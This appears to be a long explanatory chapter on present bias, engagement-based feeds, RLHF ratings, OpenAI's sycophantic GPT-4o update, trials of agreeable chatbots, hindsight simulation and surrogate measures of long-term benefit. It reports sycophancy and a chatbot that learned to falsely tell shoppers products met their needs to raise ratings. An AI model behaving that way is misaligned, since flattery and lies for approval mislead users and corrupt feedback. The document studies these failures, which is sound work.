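U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

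where u₀ is the benefit or cost now and u₁, u₂ and so on are those of later days. The factor δ works like γ and applies again for each day of delay. The factor β applies only once, to everything that isn't happening now, and a person with β below 1 has present bias. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose β = 0.6 and δ = 1, and exercise takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings 8 units of benefit the day after. The day before, both are in the future, so the person values exercising at 0.6 × (8 − 6) = +1.2 and decides to do it. On the day, the effort counts in full, so the value falls to 0.6 × 8 − 6 = −1.2 and the person stays at home, although the effort and benefit are the same.

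Someone with no present bias, who discounts each day by a constant factor of 0.6, would also value exercise at −1.2 on the day and stay at home. But this person never planned to go, because the day before they valued it at −0.72. The gym's attendance records would be the same for both people, so someone has to ask them before the day to find out which one is acting against their own plan.

A β of 0.6 makes the example clear but is probably too low for many decisions. In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger asked people to divide tedious work between dates, then let them revise the division when the first date arrived. They estimated a β of about 0.9 for work and closer to 1 for money. At β = 0.9, the person in the example would go to the gym after all, because 0.9 × 8 − 6 is positive. Present bias of that size reverses only fairly close decisions, which in this example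 means those with an effort between 7.2 and 8.

### Whether the plan or the choice should count

People who expect to abandon a plan can make that harder with what economists call a commitment device. In the exercise example, a person could agree the day before to pay a fine of 2 for staying at home. Exercise is worth −1.2 on the day, but skipping it would now mean a fine of 2, so the person goes. Only someone who foresees the problem would agree to the fine, because a person who trusts their own plan sees no need for it.

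In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank a savings account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% opened one. After a year, average savings in the whole group offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group. This is good evidence that some people want protection from their own later choices, and that such protection changes what they do.

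But accepting a commitment can also be a mistake. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that penalised them for going to the gym too little, and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Present bias can't easily explain accepting both. Some people had probably misunderstood the offer or misjudged its worth to them, so a designer can't treat every accepted commitment as a person's considered view.

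Purchases made in advance have a similar weakness. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) found that gym members who paid a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Their choice of membership reflects how often they hoped to go, and perhaps overconfidence that they would.

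Economists disagree about whether the choice on the day is an error. Many judge welfare by the long-run view, with β set to 1. They can argue that the person agrees with the plan on every other day, and that the extra weight moves to a new day each morning, so it can't reflect a lasting view about which day matters most. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology offers no evidence of such an agent. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better only if people never choose the other when both are available. By that standard, exercise is neither better nor worse than staying at home.

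A designer who cares about lifetime welfare has better reason to side with the long-run view on timing, because discomfort doesn't matter more to a life just because it is felt today. But the planner may still misjudge how large the discomfort and the benefit will be. Someone who is tired or has caught a cold may know that the discomfort of exercising will be 9 today, not 6. If new information of this kind explained most changes of plan, people would change their minds in both directions, sometimes exercising when they had planned to rest. A consistent shift towards whatever is pleasant now suggests present bias.

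Taking a reward early can also be sensible under uncertainty. In the simulations in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, agents that favoured immediate rewards did better when the world was more uncertain than they expected.

### Wanting without liking

Melioration and present bias both involve choosing something that is better at the time. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that people and animals can also want something without liking it. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives, and wanting is the pull that the reward, or a cue for it, has on behaviour. The two usually go together, but they depend on partly different brain systems.

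Rats show liking in their faces, for example by licking their lips at a sweet taste. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward*, studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats no longer ate unaided, but they showed normal signs of pleasure when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. Wyvell and Berridge (2000) produced the opposite imbalance with amphetamine, which made rats work harder for sugar when they met a cue for it, without showing more pleasure in the taste. Robinson and Berridge explain addiction similarly, as wanting that grows while liking stays the same or declines.

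This matters when training a system on clicks, because notifications and thumbnails are cues. A click measures how well the cue attracts people before they have experienced the content. Asking people how much they are enjoying the content during the experience can help identify why they chose it. Someone with present bias who stays up watching a series will probably report enjoying it, but will regret it the next morning. Someone who wants to watch without liking it may report little enjoyment even while watching.

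Most of the clearest evidence comes from rats whose brains researchers had altered, so it shows that the two can separate but not how often they do in ordinary app use. One trial has examined the same separation in people talking to an AI that seeks a relationship with them.

### What engagement tells a platform

Platforms earn most of their money from advertising, which gives them a reason to keep people watching, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains. But a platform that cared only about its users could make the same mistakes. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to benefit its users but observes only how long they stay.

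Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After an item that appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones, which amounts to taking the long-run view in the dispute about present bias. Four numbers determine what happens:

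- v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which the researchers call moreishness.

The reflective side wants 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side keeps the user there for another p/(1−p) items on average, and each of these costs W in lost time. So, for a user who visits at all,

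expected items = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The reflective side also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The table gives examples with W = 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
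| Extremely moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Sessions can grow from 5 items to 9 because a platform improved its content or because it made the content more moreish. In the first case the user's benefit rises from 5 to 9, and in the second it falls from 5 to 1. The platform can't tell which has happened from session length alone. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises until the user's benefit reaches zero, at about 10 items a session, and then the user suddenly quits. This may be why some of the heaviest users delete their accounts.

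Engagement can mislead even when nothing is moreish, because people may stay longer when it takes them longer to get what they came for. Suppose a short instructional video has v = 4 and q = 0.5, and a drawn-out series has v = 1.2 and q = 0.9. The user watches 2 items with a benefit of 6 from the short video, and 10 items with a benefit of 2 from the series. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the feed with the most engagement isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best one or holds interest for longer with items of lower value.

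The researchers also show when engagement is a good guide to welfare. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. If the items people find hard to resist are also more valuable to them, a feed can, up to a point, become both more moreish and better. The researchers compare platforms with a party host who notices that guests have emptied a bowl. Refilling it is kind if it held salad, but may not be if it held crisps.

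To find out which kind of content it is serving, a platform can ask users how long they had wanted to stay. Users of the very moreish feed would say 5 items on average, but they view 9. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this gap, since users who stay away altogether have no gap. A platform can also check whether users report more satisfaction after longer sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish.

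The model favors platforms by assuming that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit and stay away when they expect a net loss. People who misjudge this could keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off. The model also leaves out lasting effects like those that trap the workaholic. In the model, a user's interest can run out during a session, but a long session never makes later visits or life offline less rewarding.

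### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in the United States, the ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

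The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary).

| Users' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
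| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so Twitter could learn something about what they wanted from their engagement. For political tweets, however, users preferred the most recent ones to those the algorithm chose. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform, so a company looking only at time spent would have concluded that the algorithm was a clear success.

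The study doesn't show why people engage with political tweets they say they don't want. Anger may attract attention without giving pleasure, or people may enjoy a quarrel but disapprove of it on reflection. Some may have said they didn't want the tweets because they thought that was the respectable answer.

Milli and colleagues then picked the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from that user's pool of roughly twenty. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preferences can therefore favour content that flatters the reader's group. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more content from their own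 side. About half the tweets in the pool had come from the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a later, longer experiment that compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological one with a third that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very heavily. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

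Neither study establishes how a feed affects people's lives in the long run. Milli and colleagues asked for a judgement straight after each tweet, and they note that the changes they found in people's views of their political opponents may not last. An earlier experiment changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on their hostility towards political opponents.

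## Asking people for ratings, at once or after the consequences

Clicks record what people do, but a company can also ask people what they think. Milli and colleagues found that asking changed which political tweets ranked highest, so a company can learn something from ratings that it doesn't learn from behaviour. But their users rated each tweet straight after reading it. People who rate a chatbot also tend to do so at once, before they have sent the message it drafted or bought the television it recommended.

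### How ratings become a reward

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. First, people say which of two conversations they prefer, for many such pairs. Engineers then fit a reward model, a program that scores each conversation in line with those preferences. Finally, they train the chatbot by reinforcement learning to earn high scores.

The second step needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is

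probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the scores of the two conversations, and k is a number that says how reliably raters pick the one with the higher score. With k = 1, equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Engineers use the rule in reverse. If raters prefer confident answers to hesitant ones 73% of the time, confident answers end up with 1 point more. The score contains nothing about the raters' reasons, so a confident tone earns the same point whether or not the answer is right.

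Companies usually train models on several signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers for being correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, among other things. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

### A rating at the end of a conversation is a forecast

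People can immediately judge some kinds of help, such as a joke or a poem. Advice about a purchase, a quarrel or a career is useful only because of what happens next. Someone who rates such advice at the end of the conversation has to predict how it will turn out, and much of what they know may come from the conversation. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic.

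Liang and colleagues make this precise with two ways of estimating a user's utility. Utility here is the discounted total of the rewards from what the user does after the conversation.

- The foresight value is the utility the user expects, given what they believe when the conversation ends.
- The hindsight value is the utility predicted by a separate model of the world, which takes into account what the user will do but not what the chatbot said about the results.

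Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only one for sale doesn't have it. Buying a television without 8K is worth −1, buying one with 8K at the lowest price would be worth 1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| What the chatbot tells the shopper | What the shopper does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The television has 8K (false) | Buys it | 1 | −1 |
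| The television lacks 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

The lie scores 1 point higher than the truth when the reward is based on foresight, and 1 point lower when it is based on hindsight. The lie changes what the shopper does in both cases, but it improves the predicted result only when the shopper makes the prediction.

If optimism inflated everyone's ratings by the same amount, the ranking of chatbots would stay the same. The ranking becomes unreliable when the amount depends on what the chatbot says, because training then rewards whatever makes people more optimistic.

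A tutor can benefit from the same effect without saying anything false. A student who has just followed a clear worked answer may expect to solve the next problem alone, and so rate the session higher. If part of the 8 points for telling comes from misplaced confidence, telling has a smaller real advantage over teaching, even within the session.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The training included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after a reply. Adding it was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

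Before release, OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model. Five weeks before the release, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), but research on problems such as emotional reliance was not yet part of the pre-launch checks.

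The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account gives a more detailed explanation, which the company called an early assessment. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably contributed to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody outside the company can say how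 much harm the thumbs signal did by itself.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. The company had just trained the model to do well on much the same kind of judgement. Training can succeed on a test like this even if it was aimed at the wrong goal.

User feedback also helped the company recognise the problem within days of release. People can like a reply and still object to a model that always replies that way. Asking users about a week of use might therefore have revealed more than a rating button under each answer, even without any information about the consequences.

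OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good, and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It still looks at whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. The company said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness but didn't describe them.

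Return visits are better evidence than session length, because people who come back have had time to see some results. But they may also come back because they enjoy being told they are right.

### How a first rating compares with the twentieth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people rate the same chatbot for a month. They recruited 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. In the main trial, 2,028 talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

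The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user, for example through humour, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user's life. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. By varying the amount added or subtracted, they made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics.

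After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the lead had fallen to 4 points, because people had grown used to the warm versions and had come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. A company that ranked the two kinds on this question alone would have put the warm versions first either time. But a company that has to trade warmth against something else, such as accuracy, could give warmth far too much weight if it relied on the first rating.

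The ratings depended more on which question participants were asked than on when they were asked. Participants rated the warm and cold versions of the chatbot almost equally helpful, and these ratings stayed stable over the month.

People grew more attached while the appeal of the warm, relationship-seeking versions faded. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones, but most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People who had used the warm versions also became more interested in future AI companionship, by about 6 points, while a single conversation did not have this effect. For 23% of participants, wanting increased while liking fell.

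Sadness at parting isn't by itself evidence of harm, since people also miss good friends. To find out whether the attachment came with any benefit, the researchers gave people standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. After four weeks, the effects of the warm and cold versions on emotional health differed by no more than about 0.05 standard deviations. Social health was an estimated 0.04 standard deviations better with the warm versions, a difference that chance could explain.

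These ranges rule out a large average effect within a month, but not serious harm to a few vulnerable people or effects that take years. The questionnaires also miss brief pleasures. People felt about 2.5 points more positive after talking to a warm version than to a cold one. This difference shrank over the month, but it should still count if welfare is the sum of a life's moments.

In one comparison from the trial, the group that rated the chatbot higher at first had the worse outcome later. At the start, people who discussed personal matters found the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable than people who discussed politics did. A month later, their emotional health was slightly worse than the politics group's, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same. The researchers therefore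 suspect that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused direct harm, but participants were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or twenty.

### What happens when a chatbot agrees with people

The GPT-4o update went wrong mainly because the model agreed with users too readily, which is different from being warm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how common such agreement is. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had ruled against the poster, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

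The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who heard agreement felt about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The agreeable chatbot would have scored higher both on ratings and on the return visits that OpenAI tracks.

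This is good evidence that agreement can raise ratings while making people less willing to make amends, but it is weaker evidence about welfare. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not check whether people later apologised or whether the relationship recovered. They also did not establish who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, and someone who was in the right may be better off not apologising. The other two experiments avoided this problem by using disputes in which the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. Their results were in the same direction, but participants only imagined being in those disputes.

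The comparison chatbot also disapproved of what people had done. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of agreement from that of criticism.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. Their five studies involved 3,075 people. In the longest, 1,364 Americans spent three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about something possibly unwise they had done or were considering in their personal lives, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

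Throughout, people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot, found its conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. Their feeling of being understood increased over the three weeks. Warmth had not raised ratings of helpfulness in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but agreement did here. Asking users about helpfulness instead of enjoyment is therefore not enough to protect a chatbot from sycophancy.

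People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being did not differ. Further analysis suggested that they were comparing how well the chatbot understood them with how well their friends and family did.

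The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory, so another team should repeat the trial before a company relies on the result. The difference could matter a great deal if it lasted, because people depend on friends and family for decades, but a three-week trial can't show whether it does.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This is a problem for the plan in OpenAI's first statement to let users choose among several personalities, because their choices would reflect what they want in the moment, which is the preference that caused the trouble.

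### Looking for effects outside the conversation

Other companies have begun to examine what ratings miss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that Claude might lead users to distorted beliefs, value judgements that weren't their own, or actions at odds with their values. They found a severe risk of this in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

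Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe risk more thumbs-ups than average. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the pattern reversed when there were signs that the user had acted on what Claude said. The exception was people who had adopted false beliefs, who kept rating the conversations favourably even after acting on those beliefs.

These are among the few hindsight judgements researchers have from real users, and they support the idea that people judge advice differently once they know the results. They also show where the idea fails, since people who never discover a mistake have no reason to change their judgement. The sample is selective because the researchers could only see consequences that users mentioned, and people angry about bad advice may be more likely to come back and say so.

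*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial by Google DeepMind researchers in which 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about relationships. From one session to the next, participants found the chatbot more useful and felt closer to it, whether or not it had personal information about them. In two of the three groups, people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but this didn't happen in the group whose chatbot used a profile based on a survey. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't establish that the chatbot caused the decline. Regret didn't differ between the groups, but five days gave people very little time to come to regret the advice.

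Some effects of using AI can't be traced to a single conversation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. Those who stopped for longer became slightly less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The reduction in loneliness was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI.

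Most of these people used AI mainly to get things done, and some reported that they had asked other people for help when they went without it. Every answer ChatGPT would have given them might have deserved a good rating. The harm came from the habit, as it did for the workaholic. Ratings of individual answers would miss this harm, even if people gave them months later. The trial doesn't show that people should stop using AI, because its main result is about loneliness and doesn't include the value of the work ChatGPT would have helped with.

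One way to ask people about a habit is to show them a record of it first. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 52 people shared 140,000 of their chatbot prompts, and the researchers' software identified when they had relied on AI to settle subjective personal questions. Many hadn't realised how often they did this, and they were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. The group was small and had volunteered its data, and a tool that presents a habit as excessive reliance may encourage people to disapprove of it.

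All this takes time, and a company deciding whether to release a model wants an answer within days. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues offer a quicker check in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had another model judge whether each one behaved in ways that experts consider good or bad for people. The models did what the experts wanted in 68.7% of the evaluations but avoided what the experts warned against in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting users' own learning, the same problem as with the tutor. The score doesn't depend on whether users liked the conversation, so this kind of test could have helped OpenAI in April 2025. But it compares behaviour with expert opinion about what helps people, and includes no data on how anyone's life was affected.

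### Showing raters what happened

Liang and colleagues propose to change what raters know when they answer. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, keeps the three steps of RLHF but adds a simulated outcome before the rating. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer in an online shop:

1. The program creates three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see the details, but the customer has to ask about them.
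2. A simulated customer with a particular requirement questions the chatbot, then buys one product or none.
3. A language model acting as the world reveals the result, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
4. A language model acting as the judge compares two such episodes and picks the better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

For ordinary RLHF, they left out the third step, so the judge decided before learning the result. They then scored every chatbot on true utility, using the scale from the television example.

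One small model trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility was −0.71. It had learned to tell customers that products met their requirements when they didn't. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction was 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. With a much weaker simulator, the chatbot's own underlying model, true utility was still 0.12.

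These results all came from simulated customers, so the researchers also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a shopping requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. Everyone rated the service straight away. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

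| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two chatbots on immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference, and might have picked the one that misled its customers. The second rating clearly separated them. With the honest, hindsight-trained chatbot, people who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have better outcomes, but with the other chatbot there was no detectable relationship. So a rating that predicts outcomes well for one model may stop doing so after the company trains the next model on it.

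### Where simulated hindsight falls short

The shop suits the method unusually well because a table records whether a television has 8K resolution. No such table exists for whether someone should leave a job, or how much algebra a student will remember next year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture situations with many stages and long chains of cause and effect.

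They argue that errors in the simulator give the chatbot no incentive to deceive people, because nothing it says can change the simulated facts. This is right about deception, but training can still exploit a consistent error. If the simulator assumes that students who read a worked answer have understood it, a tutor trained with simulated hindsight will learn to give worked answers, and its students will learn less even though it hasn't misled them.

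The 200 participants also learned the consequences within minutes, were shopping for requirements the researchers had given them, and didn't have to live with an unsuitable television. Those who bought nothing received no new information, so they would have had no new reason to lower their rating of a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight approaches the true utility as it covers more of the future. If the rater sees the first N steps after the conversation, the possible error shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1). This is reassuring when results come quickly, but less so when a benefit is spread over years. If each step is a day and γ is 0.999, the effective horizon is about 1,000 days, and a rater who has seen only the first month would miss 0.999³¹, or about 97%, of the largest possible difference between two policies. Outcomes in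 the first month may still help to predict later ones, but the proof doesn't provide that prediction.

Real follow-ups, such as asking students a year later what they can do without help, would avoid the simulator's mistakes. The company would have to reach people who had stopped using the product, because those who stayed are probably more satisfied. Some researchers would use the answers only for evaluation, since a policy rewarded for distant outcomes may find harmful ways to achieve them.

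Delayed ratings arrive late even when they are used only for evaluation. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that pace, users surveyed six months after their conversations would be rating a model that OpenAI had already replaced about twice.

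## Choosing an early measure that predicts the late benefit

A company that replaces its model every few months can't wait a year to learn whether the model helped anyone. It can instead look for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the late outcome. For the tutor, a student's score on new problems one week after a session might be a surrogate for their score on a test taken without help a year after the course.

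Unlike simulated hindsight, a surrogate is based on what happened to real people. But those people lived under an older policy, which causes most of the difficulties with surrogates.

### Fitting the prediction

The procedure has four steps.

1. Gather records that contain both the early measurement and the late outcome for the same people.
2. Fit a rule that predicts the late outcome from the early measurement.
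3. Test the rule on past experiments that ran long enough to reveal the late outcome.
4. Use the predicted outcome as the reward for the new policy.

Suppose past students who scored 4 out of 10 after a week averaged 50 out of 100 a year later, while those who scored 6 averaged 60 and those who scored 8 averaged 70. The rule is then

predicted late score = 30 + 5 × early score

If a short trial produces an average early score of 5 for telling and 7 for teaching, the rule predicts final test scores of 55 and 65. The designer can use these predictions to reward the tutor a year before anyone takes the final test.

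One early measurement rarely captures everything that matters later. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang therefore combine many of them into a single prediction, which they call a surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements and X is what the researchers knew about the person beforehand. The index is the average late outcome of people with the same values of S and X. To estimate the effect of a new policy, researchers take the average index among people who had the policy and subtract the average among people who didn't.

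*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index of this kind with actual revenue from customers over 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. Aiming directly at revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

The reward should include early welfare as well as the predicted late outcome. In *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) give the example of job training, which can lower people's income at first and raise it in later years. People have to live on the lower income in the meantime, so the researchers either use a weighted sum of the short-term and long-term rewards or set a minimum for one of them. A student's distress during tutoring likewise counts in itself, whatever it predicts about next year.

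### What the prediction has to assume

The surrogate index gives the right answer under three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out:

- Unconfoundedness: in the short trial, no unrecorded factor affects both which policy people get and how they do. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: for people with the same early measurements and background, knowing which policy they had does not improve the prediction of the late outcome.
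- Comparability: the same early measurements and background predict the same late outcome in the old records as in the new trial.

The second is the criterion that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed for medical trials in 1989. It is written Y ⊥ A | S, X, where A is the treatment or policy and ⊥ means "is independent of". In the tutor's case, a student who scored 7 after reading worked answers must have the same prospects as a similar student who scored 7 after solving problems alone. This is doubtful, because the first student may only be repeating a method seen a week ago. If such students average 58 a year later when the rule predicts 65, the index overestimates the benefit of showing worked answers.

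*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two requirements in Prentice's criterion. The policy must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, and no unrecorded factor may influence both the early measurements and the late outcome. Adding measurements makes the first requirement more plausible. For example, a designer could record both whether the student can use the method and whether the student can explain it.

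More measurements may not help with the second problem. Keen students practise more, and they also learn more from everything else they do. Suppose each weekly hour of practice is associated with 5 extra points a year later but causes only 2 of them. A tutor that gets everyone to practise for another hour a week will add 2 points per student, but the index will predict 5. Randomising the new trial doesn't remove this error, because the 5-point estimate comes from old records of students who chose how much to practise.

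### How a treatment can improve the surrogate and do harm

Suppose a drug raises a surrogate by 1 point, and each point raises the patient's outcome by 2. The drug also directly lowers the outcome by 3, so the patient ends up 1 worse off.

| Patient | Surrogate without drug | Outcome without drug | Surrogate with drug | Outcome with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
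| C | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The surrogate predicts the outcome perfectly among untreated patients and among treated patients, and the correlation across all six results is still 0.66. Yet an index fitted to the untreated patients predicts that the drug will add 2 to the outcome, when the drug harms everyone. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment worsens the outcome.

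Comparing treated and untreated patients at the same surrogate value can reveal the harm that the correlation can't. At a surrogate of 2, the untreated patient has an outcome of 4 and the treated patient has an outcome of 1. Prentice's criterion requires these outcomes to be equal, and the gap of 3 is the treatment's direct effect.

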